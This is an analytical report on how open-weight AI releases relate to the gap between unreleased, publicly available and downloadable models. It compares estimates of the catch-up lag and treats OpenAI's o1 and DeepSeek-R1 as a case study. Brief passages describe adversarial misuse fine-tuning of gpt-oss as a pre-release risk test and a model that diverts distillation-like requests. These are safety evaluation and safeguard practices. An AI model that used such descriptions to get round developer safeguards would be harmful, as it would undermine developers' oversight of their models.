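# How open-source AI releases affect the gap between public AI capabilities and the true frontier

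## The internal, public and open-weight frontiers, and what links them

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, consists mostly of weights, the billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training and that determine what the model does with an input. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and modify it by training it further. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models on their own servers and sell access. A model is closed if outsiders can use it only through its developer's products or interface, or can't use it at all. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

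A few closed laboratories have the most capable models before anyone else can use them, and some of these models are never released. Many people hope that freely downloadable models keep public capabilities close to those of the best unreleased models, and others fear that they do. Both views are hard to assess when "the gap" can mean the distance from a laboratory's unreleased model to its product, from that product to the closest freely downloadable model, or from the unreleased model to the downloadable one.

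### Open weights and open source

Open-weight models are usually not open-source in the strict sense, though people often call them that. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also has a definition for AI. Under version 1.0, users must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. That information must cover where the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it, even if the data itself cannot be shared.

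Hardly any well-known release meets this standard. *The state of open source AI* (2026), a report by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and advocates open models, checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe. Mozilla does point to fully open models, such as one from a Swiss public consortium that released the weights, data and training code together.

Weights let people use a capability but don't include the methods for producing the next one. Releasing weights alone can therefore improve the capabilities available to customers while doing little for rival developers. A detailed paper on training methods, published without weights, has roughly the opposite effect.

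### Three frontiers and two delays

The internal frontier is the best capability in any laboratory, released or not. The public frontier is the best capability that any ordinary customer can use, in either a closed or an open-weight model. The open frontier is the best capability available in downloadable weights.

Two delays separate the three frontiers. The release delay is the time between a laboratory developing a capability and the public being able to use it. The catch-up lag is the time between a closed model's public release and the release of the first open-weight model that matches it. Suppose a laboratory has a new model working in January and releases it publicly in April, and an open-weight model matches it in September. The release delay is three months and the catch-up lag is five, so the open-weight frontier is eight months behind the internal one.

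Published estimates of how far open models lag usually compare them only with publicly released models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that this lag has averaged four months since January 2026. It measures the lag on its Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single score estimated from results on many benchmarks. The time a model spends inside the laboratory before release adds to this lag.

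That part is much harder to measure. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that governments and the public cannot reliably tell which systems a company runs internally or what those systems can do. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from Apollo Research, calls its account of how internal systems differ from released ones speculative because outsiders have so little insight into them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) separates unreleased models from internally deployed ones, since a company can give privileged internal work to a model that it also sells. Heavy internal use of a public model may be risky, but only an unreleased model that is better than anything on sale adds to the capability gap.

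A few release delays are roughly known. *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post by Buck on the blog of the safety organisation Redwood Research, gives two examples from OpenAI. GPT-4 came out about seven months after the company finished pretraining it (the long first phase of training), and o1, an early reasoning model, was kept secret for about ten months. Both figures probably overstate how long OpenAI held back a finished product. A model needs further training after pretraining, and OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it launched GPT-4. The o1 figure counts from November 2023, when OpenAI had a project called Q* but not necessarily a working product.

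Buck thinks that companies now deploy models fairly soon after training and testing them. The delay before outsiders learn roughly what a model can do can also shrink, even when they can't use it. Anthropic published evaluation results for Claude Mythos one month after it began using the model internally, but kept the model from general release.

Publicly available models can lag behind internal ones even just after a launch. Delaney and Acharya (2025) noted in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model that could achieve a gold-medal score in the leading international mathematics competition, and it did not plan to release that model for months.

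### The floor under the public frontier

The public can always use the open frontier as long as someone has the hardware to run the weights, and hosting companies sell that service. So the public frontier cannot fall further behind the internal frontier than the open frontier does. In the example, the public trails by the smaller of two lags, the three months of release delay or the eight months that open developers need. Normally the release delay is smaller, so the open frontier does not affect the gap between the public and internal frontiers.

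Open-weight releases begin to affect the gap when a laboratory withholds a model. If the laboratory in the example never releases its January model, but open-weight developers independently reach the same level in September, the public is eight months behind instead of indefinitely behind.

The conclusion depends heavily on that "if", because open developers may rely on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. A developer that needs the April product to copy from will not reach the same level in September if there was no April product, so the floor drops when the public needs it. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, attributes much of the open developers' pace to constant distillation from the best closed models. He also thinks distillation matters less as developers turn to reinforcement learning, in which a model improves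 by trial and reward. If he is right, the floor depends partly on closed releases, though somewhat less than it used to.

A company can withdraw a closed model, raise its price or bar a country from using it, but it cannot recall open weights once others have copied them, as Commey (2026) stresses in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, which models release policy. The level of the open frontier therefore does not drop, though its distance from the internal frontier can still grow if the laboratories speed up or if companies stop publishing weights. Downloading the weights is not enough to use a very large model, so Commey starts the clock for such a model only when a user also has the computing power to run it.

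An open release raises the public frontier directly only when it beats every closed model already on sale. Mozilla found that on 1 September 2026, four closed models led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmarks, with four open models behind them. An open release that enters in fifth place does not raise the public frontier by that measure. On a single task, however, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 debuted in first place on a public ranking of models that write website code, so it seems to have raised the public frontier for that task by itself. For general capability, any effect has to be indirect, through changes in what closed laboratories do.

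### How open releases could draw the public frontier forward

The sum and the floor described so far follow from the definitions. The reasoning about how an open release might change a laboratory's conduct is weaker. Each proposed channel is plausible and has some support, but the size of its effect is not established.

In an early version of the theory, Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that openness tightens the race between developers, because if everyone has the same algorithms, only computing power and data set them apart. In a set of slides, Bostrom (2017) roughly estimated the leader's advantage at a couple of years with little openness and a few months with much, with a question mark after each figure, and at zero in the limit. This gap is between the leading developer and its nearest follower. Two laboratories can be almost level while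 the public waits years for what either of them has. Applying his argument to the public gap requires a further assumption, that laboratories in a close race release sooner.

The most direct reason they might is lost sales. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) presents a game-theoretic model of release decisions in which holding an AI model back benefits defenders but costs the laboratory a fixed amount for each period it waits. An open rival could raise that cost. In another invented example, a laboratory earns 70 a month from its current model and would earn 100 from the unreleased one, so waiting costs it 30 a month. If a free model as good as the current one appears, earnings from the current model fall to 30 while the new one would still bring in 90, so waiting costs 60. The pressure to release depends on how good the free model is. One much weaker than the current product changes little, while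 one that equals the unreleased model may ruin the market for both of the laboratory's models and leave less reason to hurry.

Researchers inside and outside the companies recognise the pressure. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 of them in August and September 2025, which asked whether laboratories would release models able to speed up AI research. Ten raised financial pressure as a reason for release. "Holding a model back is expensive," a startup founder said, because laboratories must show investors growing revenue. Buck likewise doubts that OpenAI could now hold back a leading model for seven months. Neither source attributes the pressure to open models in particular. A closed rival's launch also takes sales from a laboratory, so one would need to isolate the extra pressure that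 free weights add.

Open weights may also lower prices. Once anyone can download a model, any company with suitable hardware can sell access to it, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of running it. Developers can have commercial reasons to release weights. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) treats openness as a competitive choice, a way to cut costs or enter price-sensitive markets. Lower prices let more people afford models near the public frontier, but they do not move the frontier as defined, since the best model on sale does not change.

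According to Mozilla, the price of the cheapest model in GPT-4's class fell by a factor of about sixty in 45 months. Better chips and more efficient software presumably account for some of that drop, and their effect can't be separated from that of competition using the price trend alone. Prices also sometimes rise, as when DeepSeek raised its output price by a factor of between 2.3 and 4.6 in August 2026.

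Published methods can shorten the catch-up lag because ideas are non-rival, meaning that one developer's use of a training technique does not use it up. Lambert describes Chinese laboratories that routinely build on one another's innovations, and academic researchers who study whichever open model is the current standard, first Meta's Llama and later Alibaba's Qwen. Their results then feed into the next round of models. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) analyzes an ideal case in which every domestic laboratory builds on one shared frontier. One laboratory's discovery then advances all of them, so none gains a lead from it and the reason to race disappears. The paper adds that real releases fall short of this ideal because research that a laboratory keeps private restores its own incentive to speed up. Developers of most open-weight models keep at least the data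 recipe private.

The remaining channel is arguments about safety. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with other available models and tools. A laboratory can more easily argue that releasing another model adds little risk when the models already available are more capable.

Commey models how much releasing a withheld AI model adds when users may find a substitute anyway. Suppose a user without access finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate λ per year. The chance of still lacking one after t years is e^(−λt), so if the withheld model is worth q to that user, releasing it then adds an expected q·e^(−λt). Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries, who can steal, copy or build a model, and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. After one year, a release would add about 39% of q for the adversaries and 50% for the defenders. For opportunistic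 attackers, who have almost no other route, it would add nearly all of q. The rates are assumptions, and the results do not imply that release is better. A competitor's open release raises λ by giving users another route to a substitute, so each one reduces what the next seems to add, most of all for opportunistic attackers.

OpenAI argued this way when it released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. Before the release, its staff fine-tuned the larger model for biological and cyber misuse, to imitate a capable attacker. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the fine-tuned model stayed below the company's "High" risk threshold in both fields. The company also concluded that the release would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models, because on most evaluations at least one existing open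 model already came close. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), the accompanying study, gives a slightly more cautious conclusion, that the release may contribute some new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier.

This is good evidence that the marginal-risk argument plays a part in release decisions, but weaker evidence that it moves the public frontier, since gpt-oss was behind that frontier. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), an essay in favour of openness, complains that OpenAI approved the release partly because the model was behind, two days before launching the stronger, closed GPT-5. In this case, the argument helped advance open-weight capabilities but not the public frontier.

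### How they could hold it back

A laboratory that fears copying has a reason to sell models that are less capable than its best. In interviews by Field and colleagues, twelve researchers expected laboratories to keep research-capable models internal to preserve a competitive advantage, and six mentioned security or the spread of capabilities. One interviewee, a doctoral student, predicted that companies would train a large model, never release it, and distil it into cheaper models for sale. Launches would look no different in that case, but the public frontier would consist of smaller models distilled from those at the internal frontier.

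Milder versions already exist. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passes sensitive cybersecurity requests, and requests that look like distillation, to a weaker model. Anthropic says its safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions, so ordinary customers probably lose little, though researchers whose legitimate work resembles distillation may lose more.

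Competition from free models could also reduce funding for the research that advances the frontier. Bostrom sets out the standard economic argument that a firm has less reason to produce ideas it cannot charge for, so wider access now may slow later progress. He does not think this settles the matter, because firms also do open research to attract talent, keep up with their field, or sell something else alongside it. If lower revenue slows the internal frontier while open developers continue at their old pace, the gap narrows but the public is no better off.

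A company may gain more from using a model that speeds up AI research than from selling it. Delaney and Acharya ask why a company would hand its competitors a tool that speeds up their work. Selling access would also take chips away from experiments, as ten of Field and colleagues' interviewees pointed out. One of them guessed that $100,000 of computing might replace $1,000,000 of researchers' salaries. Of the 20 who took a clear position, half expected laboratories to keep such models internal and a fifth expected public release. These are opinions from a non-random sample (the interviewers invited 182 people), and they predate most of the events of 2026.

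If open-weight competition cuts what a laboratory earns from selling access, keeping a model for internal use becomes more attractive. A free rival could therefore lead a laboratory to release its model sooner or to keep it for itself, depending on how much the model helps with research, which outsiders can rarely observe. Buck expects the pressure to release to ease if one company pulls clearly ahead by using its own models to do its research. Such a company would be least threatened by a free rival several months behind.

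Finally, leading laboratories can use open methods too. They can read every paper that DeepSeek publishes while keeping their own internal reports private. If computing power is the difference that remains once everyone has the same algorithms, the laboratory with the most of it may gain the most from a published technique. Lambert would have expected the American companies' larger resources to widen their lead, and he is surprised that the lag has held at around six months by his estimate. The steady lag is some evidence against the worry that leaders get most of the benefit, but does not rule that out, because he is comparing released models. A leader could be using the same techniques to move ahead on unreleased models.

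### What would show a pull

Open releases could plausibly widen or narrow the gap, so reasoning alone cannot show the direction or size of the effect. That requires evidence that a laboratory acted differently because of an open release. A laboratory might bring a launch forward from a date it had already set, release something it had planned to keep, or cut the price of the product that the open model competes with. In each case, the useful evidence is a record of the earlier plan, because laboratories often launch models and change prices anyway.

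The timing of releases is weak evidence that American companies launch closed models in response to open ones. In Epoch AI's list of models, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 is dated 27 January 2026, and new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI followed nine days later. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5 on 11 February, and Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 4.6 six days after that. Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 23 April. But between 5 February and 23 April the big American companies never went more than 22 days without launching a closed model, so an open model released on almost any day would have been followed by a closed one within about three weeks. The three days between Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 are also far too short to train and test a model, although they are long enough to move an announcement.

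The same sequence can have several other causes. A closed rival may have launched in the same week, both developers may have been waiting for the same generation of chips, or a laboratory may have finished its safety tests. The response to DeepSeek-R1, the open-weight reasoning model of January 2025, is hard to interpret for all of these reasons.

Statements from the people who made the decision help explain it, particularly if they date from the time and went against the company's interests. A chief executive's later remark that competition is healthy is weak evidence. Comparisons between products also help. If a company cuts the price of only the product that has a free equivalent, cheaper hardware is a poor explanation, since it would have lowered the cost of all its products. The same standard applies to claims that open releases hold the public frontier back, because a laboratory that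 tightens its controls on copying a week after an open release may have planned to do so for months.

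## Measuring the lag: Epoch AI's four-month estimate and its rivals

Estimates of the catch-up lag made in 2026 range from about two months to ten. They use different tests and different definitions of when an open-weight model has matched a closed one. Epoch AI's four-month estimate, from May 2026, is the easiest to examine because Epoch publishes the underlying scores and describes each step of its method.

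### One scale for many benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for testing models. As Epoch AI explains, a single benchmark can only rank models that score in the middle range. Two weak models may both score 0%, and two strong ones 100%, even if one model in each pair is much better than the other. Models improve quickly and soon leave the middle range, so no single benchmark can track them over several years.

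Epoch's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the statistical method, which estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same numerical scale. Researchers can then compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark, without assuming anything about how capabilities grow over time.

A simple version of the idea comes from item response theory, the statistics behind many standardised exams. If a model has ability a and a test has difficulty d, the expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−(a − d))). A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty has an expected score of 50%. One more unit of ability raises that to 73%, and one less lowers it to 27%.

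Suppose model A scores 73% on an easy test and model B scores 73% on a hard one, and neither has taken the other's test. A third model has taken both, scoring 50% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. The hard test is therefore one unit harder than the easy one, so B is one unit more capable than A. Epoch's full method is more elaborate and uses different units, but it links tests in the same way.

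### Epoch's daily comparison

Epoch AI's May estimate is the average of the lags it calculated for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, Epoch took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score so far and found the most recent date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better than that open model. The lag is the number of days since that date.

The word "significantly" matters here because an ECI score is an estimate, and a slightly different collection of benchmark results would have produced a slightly different score. Epoch measures this variation with a bootstrap. It repeatedly draws a random sample from its own benchmark results, with some results repeated and others left out, and recalculates the whole index from each sample. It compares the open model with the older leader within each sample, so a draw that happens to raise both scores favours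 neither.

Epoch uses a generous matching rule that counts the open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. Under this rule, the average lag is four months. If the open model's score must be strictly higher than the closed model's, the lag grows to six months. The average difference in score is 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11, regardless of the matching rule.

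The 5% rule is suitable for judging whether the evidence is enough to tell two models apart. A number closer to six months is better for estimating when an open model probably became as good as a particular closed one.

For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and the closed frontier passed K2.6's level on 18 November, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. By scores alone, K2.6 was therefore 153 days, or about five months, behind at its release.

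Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, 7.8 points ahead of K2.6. Until then, the best closed model in Epoch's table was GPT-5.4 Pro at 157.7, 6.1 points ahead. The launch widened the gap in score by more than a quarter, but the gap in time grew by only three days, as it would have without the launch.

The 5% rule would probably shorten K2.6's lag. K2.6 is 1.9 points below Gemini 3 Pro, and Epoch's uncertainty intervals for the two models largely overlap (148.4 to 159.3 for K2.6, and 150.8 to 161.4 for Gemini). If the two models count as level, the lag starts later, when the first clearly better model was released. If the first such models were those that Anthropic and OpenAI released on 5 February 2026, K2.6 would have been 74 days behind at its release instead of 153.

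Lags also grow between releases. If no better open model received a score in the meantime, K2.6 would have been 191 days behind by 28 May, measured by scores alone. Epoch's daily average includes this waiting time, which a count made only on launch days omits.

In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the average lag since January 2023 at three months (more exactly 3.5, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3). The average gap in score was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. The newer estimate of four months is weak evidence that open models fell another month behind, because it is well inside the earlier interval and Epoch had changed its method. The older figure is an average over levels of capability (how long open models took to reach each score), whereas the newer one is an average over days.

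Epoch gives two reasons why its four-month estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to trail closed models by more on private benchmarks than on public ones. The index also covers only models with enough public results, and leading laboratories don't always release their best models.

Missing results can also make open models look worse than they are. In October 2025, Epoch thought the current gap looked too large because it did not yet have enough results to score recent open models such as gpt-oss-120b. The May table also lacks an ECI score for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which came out on 24 April.

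### Public and private tests

The questions in a public benchmark can end up in a model's training data, by accident or on purpose. Developers can also train on tasks that closely resemble the questions. Keeping a benchmark's questions private makes both harder.

A broader comparison from 2026 timed about 110 catch-ups on 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. The researchers set a series of thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time between a closed model first crossing a threshold and an open-weight model doing so. Open models were roughly four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. In both groups the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and it has grown since. The two groups have no benchmark in common, so the shared trend is probably real.

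These are backward-looking lags. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous writer scaling01 distinguishes two gaps that people often confuse. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the frontier reached the follower's current performance. The forward-looking gap is a forecast of how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier.

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek-R1 crossed several of the same thresholds on 20 January 2025, about 4.3 months later. The 17-benchmark comparison assigns this gap to January, making it backward-looking. A forward-looking gap would instead be assigned to September, when the closed model was released. That method would bias the most recent figures because it would leave out every threshold that no open model has crossed yet, and those are likely to include the longest waits.

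Two estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro, the larger model of the April 2026 release, trails the frontier differ by a factor of almost four, which shows how much the choice of benchmarks matters. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and found that the model reached the level of Claude Sonnet 4.6 after 2.2 months, the smallest gap in that analysis. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, put it about eight months behind the leading American models. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, the model did worse in CAISI's private testing than DeepSeek's own technical report suggested.

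CAISI's tests covered cybersecurity, software development, mathematics, natural science and abstract reasoning. This mix could account for some of the difference, since open models are further behind on some skills than on others. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a lag of six to seven months on cyber tasks and about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture during assembly. An American agency that compares Chinese models with American ones may also have a stake in the answer. But CAISI's eight-month estimate is consistent with the private benchmarks in the broader comparison.

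The private figures also have problems, most of which make the lag look longer than it is. People who run a private benchmark don't want to send its questions to a Chinese developer's servers, so they often use an outside hosting company that promises not to keep the data. Some hosts introduce small, hard-to-detect faults when they run open models, which lowers the models' scores. Developers of closed models have also had some access to private benchmark material. OpenAI has had access to material from FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and testing a closed model on the ARC-AGI puzzles means sending the puzzles to its developer. Either could have helped closed models cross thresholds early.

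Luck introduces a smaller bias. The first model to cross a threshold has often had a lucky run, and because benchmark organisers usually test more closed models than open ones, closed models get more chances to cross early by luck. The researchers also had to decide which crossings to trust when a benchmark had not tested every important model. They had Claude Opus 4.7 make the initial decisions and overruled it in several cases, each time to include a data point.

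Even so, the figures from private benchmarks are probably the better guide to how a model will do on work outside any benchmark. The researchers suspect that the lag on real tasks is longer still. They reason that developers train on the kinds of tasks found in benchmarks, including private ones, and that large closed labs have more varied data and more feedback from paying customers. They call this speculation, and their data can't test it.

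Artificial Analysis, the company behind the index that yaroslavvb used, has since moved towards private tests. In September 2026, it gave more weight to held-out questions "to prevent gaming" and dropped a science benchmark that the best models had mastered (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Version 5, in late October, was the first version of the index built mostly on private datasets. Lags measured before and after these changes aren't directly comparable, because changing the tests can change the measured gap even if the models stay the same.

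### Task lengths and days since release

Mozilla reached an estimate close to Epoch's with different data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a human expert would need. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's results and found that open-weight models reach a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones. In these trends, task length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones.

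In 4.4 months, the length of closed models' tasks grows by a factor of 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, which is the ratio Mozilla reports between closed and open models' task lengths. But if both doubling times held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction, and the doubling times are probably too uncertain to support that forecast. Mozilla's fit also isn't enough to confirm Epoch's estimate, because the 17-benchmark comparison counts METR's tasks among its private tests, where the typical lag is about twice as long.

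According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla's chief technology officer described the report as partly advocacy, but it includes figures that weaken its own headline. The four-month lag applies to open models that a hosting company runs on a large cluster. The weights of Kimi K3, one of the strongest open models at the time, take up about 1.56 terabytes. The lag is much longer for a company that wants to run a model on one machine of its own. The best open model that fits on a single server scores ten points below the leader on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below.

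The most recent estimate, dated 3 December 2026, is from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which counts back to the day a publicly available closed model first matched or beat an open model's score. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which uses item response theory to put models released years apart on the same scale. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

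Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro depends on the day of the count. The model was 64 days behind when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, though the model hadn't changed. His figures for other flagship models, including 95 days for Kimi K3 and 130 for DeepSeek-R1, are from their launch days, when an open model is closest to the frontier. His matching rule is stricter than Epoch's 5% rule, because he counts the lag from the day a closed model first equals the open model's score. He still gets lags of two to six months, which suggests that the choice of day and index matters at least as much as the matching rule.

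A short lag can also hide a large difference in capability. In June 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Intelligence Index, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. But Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, which scored 60. As yaroslavvb points out, the 3.4-month lag does not reflect that nine-point gap.

Raschka's count gives a rough idea of how long open developers then took to catch up. Kimi K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5's level by 4 November at the latest, 148 days after Fable 5 came out. So the gap in June was about three and a half months looking backward on one index, and up to five months looking forward on another.

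### How Llama 3.1 405B was both 71 days and a year behind

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released on 23 July 2024, was the strongest open-weight model of its time, and estimates of its lag seem to contradict each other. Raschka puts it 71 days behind the closed frontier. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on WeirdML, a private benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, says that open models needed more than a year to replicate GPT-4 and did so with Llama 3.1 405B.

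Both counts can be right because they start from different closed models. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, 71 days before Llama's release, so Raschka's count measures from the first closed model to reach Llama's score. The WeirdML count measures from the original GPT-4 of 2023, specifically its June version, the earliest one the test could be run on. A single open release can match several generations of closed models at once, and the lag is longest when measured from the oldest.

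The two starting points are far apart in time because closed models improved little between them. In Epoch's October 2025 scores, GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-4o scores 128.4, a gain of about two and a half points in fourteen months. Llama 3.1 405B, at 128.1, is almost level with GPT-4o. At that pace, one point amounts to about six months of lag. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, closed models gained 8 points in eight and a half months, so one point amounted to only about one month. Small errors in the scores therefore change lag estimates for 2024 much more than those for 2026.

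Epoch considered Llama 3.1 405B to be on a par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model in July 2024, so in that sense the lag was zero that month. Claude scored 130.0, about two points higher, but Epoch does not count differences that could be noise.

All three lags are for the same model on the same day. The one-year lag is the right number for someone who had waited since 2023 to run a GPT-4-class model on their own machines. Raschka's 71 days is more useful for judging how close Meta was to its competitors in July 2024. The lag of zero means the benchmarks couldn't separate Llama from the leader, which doesn't prove the models were equal.

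### A gap that opens and closes

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, argue that the gap between open and closed developers grows and shrinks in cycles, rather than holding steady as an average lag suggests. A closed laboratory finds a new training method, builds a model with it and jumps ahead. Other developers then work out what the laboratory did, partly by distillation, and close the gap until the next new method appears.

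They divide the history of language models into three eras and use different benchmarks for each, because they think a benchmark suits only the models of its time. For each era they ran a small set of tests, set the best result on each test to 100 and averaged the scores. They ran most of the tests themselves and served the open models with the software and hardware in use when those models came out, which should reduce errors from faulty hosting.

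In the first era, developers mainly made models larger. Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 39.9 in 2023 against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a gap of 35.8 points. Llama 3.1 405B closed that gap in July 2024, and in December DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 against GPT-4o's 95.5. Meanwhile, OpenAI had been making GPT-4 cheaper and faster, which helps explain why its scores rose so little.

The second era, of models that reason at length before they answer, began with o1-preview in September 2024. DeepSeek-R1 was 12.1 points behind when it came out, and an updated R1 closed the gap in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview. The third era is that of agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a computer terminal. The report dates its start to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and Kimi K2.6 passed that model's score 4.8 months later.

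From this, Cloutier and colleagues conclude that open models take half as long to catch up in each new era. The cyclical account itself fits the other evidence fairly well. In the 17-benchmark comparison, too, the lag was shortest around DeepSeek-R1 and grew afterwards. According to Mozilla's July 2026 edition, as reported in Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, closed models led by 8 percentage points in January 2024 and by half a point that August. The two were almost level in February 2025, before the closed models' lead grew again to 3.3 points.

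The claim about halving is weaker. It uses three eras, and the result depends on which model starts each one. GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on the third era's tests, and an open model needed six months to pass it. With GPT-5.2 as the starting point, the time to catch up fell from eight and a half months to six, well short of half. Cloutier and colleagues chose Opus 4.5 because they thought it was the first agent that people could rely on, which is a reasonable choice but not one based on the scores.

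They also measure how long open developers take to match the first closed model of an era, and by then the closed laboratories have released newer ones. When Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 in April 2026, Anthropic was already selling Opus 4.7. OpenAI and Anthropic released a model every 51 days on average in the third era, compared with every 120 days in the second and 213 in the first. Open developers could therefore match the first closed model of each era sooner and still be as far behind the current leader as before.

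The estimated lag also depends on the choice of tests. By Raschka's count, DeepSeek-R1 reached the level of o1-preview after 130 days. On the SemiAnalysis tests, an open model took eight and a half months to catch up. On WeirdML, no open model had matched OpenAI's o1 models after eleven months, even though the updated R1 was already out. Cloutier and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their scores, writing that Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on their composite but that they still prefer Fable for their daily work.

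An earlier post on the blog of the AI company Doubleword, Dborin's *Prediction*, extrapolated the shrinking gap on the Artificial Analysis index and predicted that a frontier open-weight model would come out on 3 December 2026. In Raschka's count on that day, the best open model was 93 days behind and had 337 points to Claude Fable 5.2's 368. Raschka and Dborin used different indices, but a gap of that size is hard to reconcile with the prediction. If the gap moves in cycles, a straight line through one period of narrowing will predict a meeting point that the next advance by a closed model pushes back.

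### Models outside the count

None of these estimates includes the release delay. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. One system missing from the estimates is an AI co-mathematician from Google DeepMind, which is listed in Epoch's table as "Unreleased", dated 8 May 2026, with no ECI score.

Cloutier and colleagues briefly consider the delay as a possible objection to their own result. If Anthropic and OpenAI now spend longer on safety tests than Chinese developers do, open models will seem to catch up faster than they really do. They reply that such delays are not new, since GPT-4 came out about seven months after its training. If, as they assume, Anthropic finished training Claude Mythos in mid-February 2026, only 114 days passed before it released Claude Fable 5.

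That reply addresses the trend but not the total lag. If their assumption is right and Fable 5 is the public form of the same advance, the 114 days are added to the wait of up to 148 days before an open model passed Fable 5 on Raschka's index. Anyone who relied on downloadable weights would then have been up to 262 days, or almost nine months, behind the laboratory, even though none of the launch-day lags that Raschka lists for 2026 is longer than six months. The calculation is possible only because Anthropic released Fable 5. If a laboratory never releases a model or publishes its results, there is no public date to count from and no score for an open model to match.

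## OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1: an open release and the response to it

OpenAI had o1 for months before releasing it, and DeepSeek responded with an open-weight model, DeepSeek-R1, soon after the release. These dates give rough estimates of the release delay and the catch-up lag. OpenAI had also announced several of its plans before R1 appeared, so comparing those plans with what it did afterward is a fairly direct test of whether an open release changed a closed laboratory's behavior.

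### Fourteen months from Q* to R1

OpenAI had held a model back before. It released ChatGPT in November 2022, during GPT-4's seven-month release delay, so the public was discovering chatbots through an older model while OpenAI already had a much better one.

With o1, OpenAI held back a new technique as well as a new model. Before answering, o1 writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Buck says OpenAI was secretive about the technique at first, though he has heard that the company wrongly assumed its competitors knew about it.

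OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1-preview that September, reported that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught the model to use its chain of thought, and that scores rose with more training and more time to think. The company did not explain how the training worked. It also showed users a summary instead of the raw chain of thought, citing user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the model's reasoning. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI didn't want rivals to train on reasoning it had paid to develop.

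DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, catching up with o1-preview after 4.3 months. Adding o1's release delay of about ten months puts people who relied on downloadable weights a little over fourteen months behind OpenAI. That is probably an overestimate, because the delay is counted from the early project Q*.

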